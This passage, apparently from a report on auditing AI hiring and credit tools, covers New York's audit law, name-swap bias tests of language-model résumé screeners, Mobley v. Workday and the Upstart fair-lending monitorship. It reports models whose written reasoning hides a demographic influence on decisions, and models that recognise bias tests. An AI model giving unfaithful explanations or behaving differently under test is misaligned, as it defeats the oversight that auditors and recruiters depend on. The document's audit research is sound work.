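The department's attitude may be changing faster. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October news report in The Chief. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November client note *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work and to list the automated hiring tools they use. Penalties under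 Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and the employer is liable for them because the law doesn't hold the developer responsible for the audit.

### What an employer can learn from a developer's audit

Suppose a developer gives an employer considering a screening tool a recent audit with an impact ratio of 0.95 for every group. If the auditor used real records and few are missing, the employer can conclude that the tool selected the groups at similar rates across all the developer's clients. If the tool had done badly on this measure, the employer would have good reason to question the developer closely before signing a contract.

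An employer learns very little about its own hiring from an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose an audit pools 25,000 applicants from each of two groups, with selection rates of 50% and 47.5%. One client supplied 500 applicants from each group, and its rates were 50% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.60 with a z-score above 6. Removing this client would raise the pooled ratio only from 0.950 to 0.957. A reader could not detect the client's serious disparity from the audit, and the client could lawfully post the same reassuring summary as the other clients.

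The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. Impact ratios don't take job performance into account, and a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. The law doesn't require audits to cover disability or age, though age discrimination is the main issue in a lawsuit against the software company Workday. It requires no robustness testing, so an employer won't learn from the audit whether a slow internet connection or a badly formatted résumé changes an applicant's score.

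Before buying a tool, the employer can ask the developer for results on similar jobs at the cut-off the employer plans to use. It can also ask how many people in those results were of unknown race and how many of them the tool selected. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a developer's audit complies with the law. Once the tool is in use, the employer can run the two-part test on its own applicants, job by job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 50% and 39%, it would need about 320 applicants from each group, all of whom had stated their race or sex. A large retailer might have that many within weeks, but a firm that fills a few posts a year may never have them, and the developer's results on comparable jobs are likely to remain its best evidence.

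## Name-swap tests of language models that screen résumés

An employer with too few applicants for a reliable impact ratio can test the system with invented ones. In a name-swap test, the tester puts names that suggest different groups on copies of the same application and compares the system's outputs. Since the copies are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from the name. Changing the name is a perturbation of the input, so this bias test works in the same way as a robustness test.

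Researchers have run name-swap tests mainly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which employers now use to score, rank and summarise résumés. The results conflict, with some models favouring white or male applicants, others favouring Black or female applicants, and many showing no measurable preference. This is partly because the models differ and partly because a small change in the prompt or the form of the answer can create or remove a gap.

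### Counting the pairs that disagree

Economists developed the method to study human employers. For a 2004 article, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

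Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, replaced the human employer with a language model. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name, which came from the lists used in the field experiments. Using a fixed prompt, they told the model to act as an HR manager, gave it the job's basic details and one profile, and told it to answer only yes or no on whether to call the applicant. They set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling among likely ones. Then they counted the pairs in which the two names got different answers.

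GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both names the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. Only the other 1,396 pairs show which group the model favours. It answered yes for only the white name in 953 of them and for only the Black name in 443. The callback rate was therefore higher for white names by (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If the model had no preference between the groups, each disagreeing pair would be like a coin toss, with about 698 pairs expected on each side. Write b and c for the two counts:

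χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If there were no preference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs written for the same advertisement are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis treating each advertisement as one unit, and the gap remained clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

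Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the same answers had come from two unrelated groups of applicants, the two-proportion test used for impact ratios would give a z of about 8. The paired test gives the equivalent of 13.6, because differences in qualifications between applicants cancel out.

A gap this certain can still easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all profiles, so the impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98. The gap looks larger in the rejection rates. The model rejected roughly 10% of profiles with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so an applicant with a Black name was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

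### Smaller or reversed gaps in later models

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on thirteen models released from 2024 to April 2026. Nine favoured Black names, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Released | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points (plus favours white names) | Pairs with different answers |
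|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

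The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then improved. The change in results from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini would fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it. They also included only one model from 2023, so their results don't establish that other models of that year favoured white names. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues got a similar result by changing names and pronouns in job applications. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they found that eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than white men with identical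 qualifications. Impact ratios had been too imprecise to show whether the models were biased. A preference for Black or female applicants is no more acceptable in a screening tool than the older preference for white or male ones, since both treat equally qualified people differently.

The last column of the table shows that GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, even though it has almost no gap. It accepted only 13% of profiles, or about 6,200, so nearly half of the accepted profiles were paired with a rejected one that differed only in the name. The gap hides these rejections because they fell about equally on both groups, and McNemar's test gives a value of only 0.5.

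Some of these reversals may not come from the names, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite research on clinical decisions in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their answers when the prompt stayed the same. A tester needs to measure how often this happens before attributing reversals to the names.

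An applicant's name can also change a model's output without favouring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, with eight names for each résumé. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job changed more, mostly in a few extreme cases, and these changes affected the decisions of a model that read the summaries. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" and warn that an audit that compares only group averages may miss it. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has a fair complaint even if someone from another group lost one for the same reason.

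### Gaps that appear when the prompt becomes realistic

Most name-swap tests use short, generic prompts, whereas an employer's prompt may describe the company and the sort of person it wants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) measured how much this difference affects the results.

They began with a simple set-up in which earlier researchers had found little bias. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest different races and genders, then had each model decide whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gaps between groups were about two points or less.

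Next they added a company's name, location and text about its culture from its public careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions against discrimination stayed in place. With details about Meta in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white applicants and female over male ones.

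A 12-point gap matters more when the model is more selective. The impact ratio is 0.81 if the model selects 62% of one group and 50% of the other for interview, but 0.45 if it selects 22% and 10%.

Requiring the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta prompt, but the gap returned when the prompt also specified the top 10%. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. An employer can't safely predict from a prompt's wording which way the model will be biased.

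The model's written explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender, had GPT-4o review them as well, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic cue changed the decision, without any acknowledgement in the reasoning. A recruiter who reads one explanation at a time will see a plausible account of the applicant's skills, and can detect the difference in treatment only by comparing the results for both copies of the résumé.

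The study also tried a repair inside the model. The researchers compared the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it reads, for texts about white and Black people and for texts about men and women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u for race and another for gender. For each one, they moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

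The method reduced every tested gap to below 2.5 points, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by up to 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a model over the internet would have to ask the developer to apply it.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, the résumés came from one field, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an attempt to provoke bias in three current models with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit. Race and gender gaps stayed very small, so gaps of 12 points may now be less common. A casual prompt still produced a modest preference for applicants who seemed more experienced.

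### How the form of the answer changes the result

A tester can have the model rate applicants one at a time, compare two of them, or rank a list. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that a rule about ties could decide the outcome. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, varying only a section on community activities and interests that hinted at an ethnic background. Nine models compared the versions in pairs.

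When the prompt forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio relative to the Anglo version was 0.39, which would normally indicate severe adverse impact. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Models forced to choose mostly picked whichever candidate came first. They also preferred a résumé with neutral extra text to one with text suggesting any of the five backgrounds, including Anglo.

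Chen and Xiao conclude that the 0.39 is an artifact of the forced choice. This is a good reason to disregard the figure for a tool that scores each applicant separately. It is a weaker reason for a tool that must choose ten people from two hundred, because that tool has to separate similar applicants somehow. If the real system forces choices, the test should too, and it should show each pair in both orders.

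Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a larger check on the effect of format. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five 2026 models. They fixed their main test before collecting data, which prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones.

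They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after the correction. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, also within the range of chance.

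Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them, because a null result is weak evidence if the test couldn't have detected a gap. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Separate calculations ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charitable-aid study, but they didn't rule one out in lending or triage.

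The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking about as much as race did. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 of a place in a ranking of four. That effect was at least as large as the biggest demographic effect, though the difference could be due to chance. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically or by arrival time, the same people will get this advantage every time.

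Models can also identify an obvious test. When the four candidates in a list differed only in their names, the models always declared a tie. When later asked an open-ended question about the request's purpose, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, but such a list can't reveal a preference if there is one. When the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications, only 2% of the open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test. It is therefore better to use a list of candidates of mixed quality, with each group appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

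In a side experiment with reworded instructions, the name groups received different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw a gap of 0.32 rating points against Black names, but it fell to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

Their null result is compatible with the 12-point gaps because they used minimal prompts, usually with the models' reasoning switched off. That is closer to the simple set-up in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. The result offers some reassurance to employers that use minimal prompts, but employers that include a page of company culture in the prompt still need to run their own test.

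### Three outputs and four kinds of cue

Recruitment software may do more than decide whom to interview, and a model that treats groups similarly in one task can treat them differently in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two genders and six ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable job titles and wrote a short recommendation.

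All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, whether the prompt described a busy recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The types of job listed differed much less, with slightly more managerial titles for men. The recommendations used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about assertiveness for women, largely because the models picked up wording that the researchers had put in the résumés.

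One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, estimated $899 more a year in pay for the male version. In the callback test by Gao and colleagues, the same model favoured women by 1.85 points. An employer that tested only pay or only interview decisions would miss that the model's preference reverses between the two.

The comparison isn't exact, because the salary study also varied the wording of the résumés, using words such as "decisive" in male résumés and "empathetic" in female ones. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptive words. Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter description, while a male name, title and pronoun raised it in four. Where the name, title and pronoun had a measurable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the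 gap. A test that changed only names would have missed the rest, though an employer might reasonably regard some of the wording, such as "technical lead", as relevant to pay.

Different cues for the same identity can give opposite results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of suggesting that a user was Black or white: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an outright statement. The study used 14.8 million requests for medical, pay and legal advice, not résumés. It tested three models on these three kinds of advice, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues for race gave gaps in opposite directions that sampling error couldn't explain. If the direction shown by most cues is taken as correct, a tester using only one cue would have got the direction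 wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

Some name-swap tests may find no difference because names are a weak cue. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess users' race, it identified 99% of Black users when they stated their race outright, but only 9% to 36% from distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. A model that doesn't connect a name with a group may pass a name-swap test and still react to stronger signs. A model can also react to a cue without guessing the group from it. OLMo-2, a smaller model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models.

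Some employers remove names before screening, but résumés can still contain cues to an applicant's ethnic background. The models tested by Chen and Xiao identified the intended background from community activities and interests alone 76% of the time. They were always right when the text was explicit, but when the hints were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The shared effect on suitability scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100. In Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, however, models favoured anonymous applicants with ties to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

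Most of this research uses American names and categories. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) briefly reviews the Indian evidence, describing one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which changing names associated with gender, caste and region had no significant effect. An employer in India would need to test with local cues, because it could learn little about caste from the published results for Black and white American names.

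### A test for one employer's tool

An employer should test the exact setup it plans to use, including the full prompt, model version, output format and decision threshold. It can take old applications for a real vacancy, make copies that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name, and send them through the system as if they were new. If the tool ranks applicants in batches, the test should use batches of the same size and vary the order of the applicants.

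A small difference in score changes the decision only for applicants near the threshold. Two copies of a résumé that score 71 and 69 get the same decision if the threshold is 60 and different decisions if it is 70. An employer should therefore apply McNemar's test to the decisions at its own threshold, and look at average scores separately.

The number of pairs it needs depends on how often the name changes the answer. Write ψ for the share of pairs that disagree and d for the smallest gap the employer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual 5% test, the approximate number of pairs is:

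n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

If the model's decision differs between the two résumés in 6% of pairs, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs. If it differs in 12%, detecting the same gap takes about 2,350. The pairs should come from many different résumés. Even an employer that hires ten people a year can usually afford to send a model a few thousand requests, and the test doesn't require asking real applicants about their race.

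Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, because with only one name a tester can't tell whether the model is responding to the group or to that name. Adding another cue, such as a membership or a college, would help when the model doesn't connect the name with a group. The employer should also introduce a known disparity, for instance by slightly lowering one group's scores before the analysis, and confirm that the test detects it. The acceptance criterion should limit both the gap between groups and the share of decisions that change with the name, since the GPT-oss-120b result would pass a limit on the gap alone.

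Test results from a different model or configuration are a poor substitute for testing the one in use. In the medical study by Young and Matthews, the models and their settings affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Almost no differences between patient groups remained significant after correction, but the share of answers giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across 24 configurations of 17 models.

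For the same reason, a test result may not hold after the model changes. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in favour of women shrank from 5.80 points to 0.41, while a racial gap that had not been statistically significant became a significant 0.70 points in favour of Black names. If an employer audits yearly and the developer replaces the model in the second month, the new model goes untested until the next audit. The employer can require notice of model changes in its contract and repeat the test after each one, as well as after any change to the prompt, answer format or threshold.

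A tool can pass a name-swap test and still discriminate. Suppose it marks applicants down for career breaks, and more women than men have taken them. Both copies of the résumé contain the same break, so the tool treats them alike and passes, but it will reject more women in practice. Only results from real applicants can show this. Name swaps also work poorly for detecting age bias, because names are a poor guide to age. The tester would have to change graduation dates or years of experience, which can also change how qualified the applicant looks.

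### Mobley v. Workday and the developer's liability

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools concerns this second kind of discrimination. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using its platform and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software disproportionately screens out people because of race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he doesn't claim that Workday was his employer or would have been, so the case tests whether a developer can be liable for screening applicants on its customers' behalf.

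In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for northern California provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on paper but harm older people more. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Lin ruled that the claim could proceed.

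Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 bears most directly on developers. Workday had argued that it could be liable under California's discrimination law only if its customers were. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this and held that the law makes a company in Workday's position directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. Because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs the tools from California, they can sue under California law even if they live elsewhere. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

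Workday asked to appeal the ruling on age immediately. In early July, Lin refused because an appeal at that stage would not end the case sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). This is the latest ruling, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In filings of November 10, Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. The hearing is set for March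 9, 2027.

After the June ruling, leaving the final decision to customers may not protect a developer in California. Employers also face legal risk, because New York's audit law makes them responsible for the audit, and Workday's defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. The argument over who was scored also shows why good records are useful. An employer that keeps the model version, prompt, settings and score for each application can establish whether and how its tool scored a particular person, and can rerun the application with another name if the developer still offers that version.

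## Upstart's credit model and the search for a less discriminatory alternative

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose AI model helps partner banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. From 2020 to 2024, Upstart let an outside law firm test the model for bias and publish the results. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones, so it looked for a less discriminatory alternative, the US legal term for a version that would narrow the gap and predict almost as well. The firm found a promising one but never agreed with Upstart on how much accuracy a lender must give up.

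### From a report on colleges to an independent monitor

Upstart opened its platform in 2014, hoping to approve more people with short credit histories by using other information, including their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a report that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the conclusion. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then joined the Center in pressing the company.

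Upstart changed the model before testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group matched other colleges on average. The later tests covered only the changed model, so nobody measured the effect of these changes.

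In December 2020 the three organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under their agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the firm would check for adverse impact and look for alternatives that maintain the model's "predictiveness". The later dispute was mostly about what counts as maintaining predictiveness. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models, but the monitor's results would be public.

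Relman Colfax published *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* as four reports. The first (April 2021) sets out the law, the second (November 2021) explains the tests and gives early results, the third (September 2022) covers the search for less discriminatory alternatives, and the fourth (March 2024) describes the disagreement that ended the work.

The tests follow the questions then used to assess disparate impact in lending under US law. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage? If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, and could another model serve that need with less disadvantage? Relman Colfax assumed that Upstart could show a business need and concentrated on the other two questions.

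### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Outside mortgages, US lenders usually don't record an applicant's race. Upstart therefore supplied estimates made with a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method takes the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. With only two groups, the calculation is:

odds of being Black = odds from the surname × (share of all Black people who live in the area ÷ share of all white people who live there)

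Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 1 to 1. If the applicant's area is home to 0.03% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people, the odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Relman Colfax then counted the person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one, rather than assigning them to one group.

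Even when every applicant's estimated probability of being Black is right, the measured gap in approval rates can be wrong. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants who each have a 70% chance of being Black and 1,000 who each have a 10% chance, where all applicants who are not Black are white. If it approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants in each set, the true impact ratio is 0.80. It approves 430 people in the first set and 490 in the second. Weighting these approvals by the probabilities gives estimated approval rates of 43.75% for Black applicants and 47.5% for white applicants, for a ratio of 0.92.

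The method understates the gap by more than half because it counts part of each Black applicant's refusal as a white applicant's. The estimate would be correct if race made no difference to approval within each set, and it would exaggerate any disadvantage to Black applicants if they were approved more often than white applicants within each set.

The monitor's reports don't state how large this error was for Upstart. Relman Colfax left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable, so the tests didn't measure how the model treated those groups. New York City forbids such estimates in its hiring audits, so the audit figures leave out many applicants.

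### Approval rates and prices

Relman Colfax calculated each group's impact ratio against a reference group, such as white applicants or men. It investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The firm reasoned that smaller gaps are worth pursuing in lending because a lender can fairly easily rebuild a credit model and measure the effect, which an employer often can't do with a hiring test.

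The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in all three periods examined, from early 2021 to early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. The public reports don't give the exact ratios, so readers can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was also below 0.80.

The firm deliberately did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. Comparing only applicants with similar credit scores would hide any disparity caused by relying on those scores, and a different model might rely on them less. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, but a model with a smaller gap could still exist.

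For interest rates, Relman Colfax used the standardised mean difference:

d = (group's average rate − reference group's average rate) ÷ standard deviation of all rates

It treated a d above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and two groups pay 22% and 20% on average, d is 0.25, so a two-point difference would pass. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates, but all the differences were below the threshold. The joint announcement, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Protect Borrowers, 2024), states that the monitor found no pricing disparities, which overstates the results.

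Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, and a pricing program turns those predictions into an interest rate. The lender refuses the applicant if the rate is above its maximum, so a lender with a low maximum turns away people whom another lender would accept at a higher rate. The 2021 test used the terms of a large partner bank with the most permissive maximum, so the approval gap may have been wider at stricter lenders.

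### Variables that stand in for race

A model that never receives an applicant's race can still use a substitute for it, such as the applicant's neighbourhood in a segregated city. Relman Colfax looked for close proxies, which are variables that help the model predict only or mainly because they correlate with a protected characteristic. US law generally treats using a close proxy as intentional discrimination, even if the model approves every group at the same rate.

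The firm trained simple models to predict borrowers' race, sex and age group from all of Upstart's variables. It scored them with F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate, and where a perfect score is 1. The table compares the better of two models with random guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers.

| Predicted characteristic | F1 from guessing | F1 from Upstart's variables |
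|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax judged the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, and no single variable stood out. Errors in the race labels, which were estimates, may explain some of the difficulty in predicting race.

Age was easy to predict, so the firm checked whether the variables that predicted it were useful for any other reason. It retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without those variables. A variable that only separated the two age groups would be useless within either one. Removing the variables had a small but statistically significant effect on performance in at least one of the groups, so they apparently carried other information. The test is incomplete, though, because a variable could still separate 25-year-olds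 from 60-year-olds within the younger group. The firm advised Upstart to limit variables such as graduation year by treating all values beyond a certain point as equal.

These checks can't completely rule out proxies for race, because machine-learning models combine variables internally, and a combination may act as a proxy when none of its parts does. The checks also don't explain the approval gap, since ordinary credit variables can produce one without being proxies.

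### How the search works

Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well from the same data. If they choose among them only by accuracy, they may pick one with a larger racial gap than necessary. The search for a less discriminatory alternative also compares the models by the size of that gap.

In Relman Colfax's version, a program chose a subset of Upstart's variables, adjusted the settings that control training, and retrained the model. It then measured the new model's error and disparities and tried another subset. Thirty variables have more than a billion possible subsets, and Upstart had many more than thirty variables, so the program used optimisation techniques to find promising combinations instead of trying them all. Relman Colfax used race only to compare the finished models, never as an input to them.

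The firm would also reject a candidate model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsened a gap already below that level, or predicted risk much less accurately for another group. It would accept a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 while lowering the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the slight decline for women could block a large improvement for Black applicants.

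In this invented example, a lender tests its current model and three candidate models on 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, 3,800 of whom would default. Each model approves 5,760 applicants, and each default costs the lender $6,000.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Accuracy | Approved borrowers who default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
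| Current | 4,800 | 960 | 0.80 | 90.0% | 280 | $1.68 million |
| Candidate X | 4,780 | 980 | 0.82 | 90.0% | 280 | $1.68 million |
| Candidate Y | 4,700 | 1,060 | 0.90 | 89.8% | 290 | $1.74 million |
| Candidate Z | 4,640 | 1,120 | 0.97 | 88.8% | 340 | $2.04 million |

Candidate X does not increase losses but barely narrows the gap. Y approves 100 more Black applicants than the current model and increases losses by $60,000, or 3.6%. Z removes most of the remaining gap but increases losses by 21%. A lender that refuses any fall in measured accuracy will choose X, while one that decided in advance to accept a fall of half a point will choose Y.

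With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The current model's accuracy could therefore easily differ by more than 0.2 points on another sample. Upstart and its monitor disagreed about whether this justifies calling Y equally accurate.

### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

Upstart judges its models by a confidential error score, where lower is better, that covers both default and early repayment. Relman Colfax used five rounds of validation to calculate a standard error of 10 points for the current model's average score. It was prepared to recommend an alternative whose average was no more than 10 points worse.

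Two of the many alternatives were analysed in full. Both narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Expected annual return for investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

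Upstart would earn more in fees from either model because it is paid for each loan. The banks and investors would bear the direct losses, and Upstart could suffer later if they took their money elsewhere. However, the profit estimates are probably too low because they assume the current model's predictions are correct, although the firm found that the model overestimated defaults. They also leave out profits from applicants Upstart refused who would have repaid.

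Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the current model did, which eases the worry that a fairer model would lead to loans for people who can't afford them. Its extra error therefore seems to come mainly from predicting early repayment less accurately. Early repayment costs investors interest but doesn't put borrowers in difficulty. Model 4 missed more defaulters, though it also wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay.

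Relman Colfax also ran a small robustness test. It trained simplified versions of the current model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the current model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. Some of the current model's advantage may disappear when conditions change. This is weak evidence, though, because the test covered only one later quarter and the firm had used data from that quarter when choosing which variables to remove.

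The firm would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4. But Upstart had already updated its model by the time the firm finished, so the firm recommended applying the same method to future versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart objected to the way Relman Colfax compared the models. These invented error scores, from five parts of a dataset, illustrate the disagreement.

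| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 520 | 480 | 505 | 470 | 525 | 500 |
| Alternative | 524 | 486 | 509 | 476 | 530 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 11 points, so Relman Colfax would accept any alternative averaging up to 511, including this one at 505. Upstart would instead look at the difference between the two models on each part. The alternative is worse on every part, and the average difference of 5 points is about 11 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

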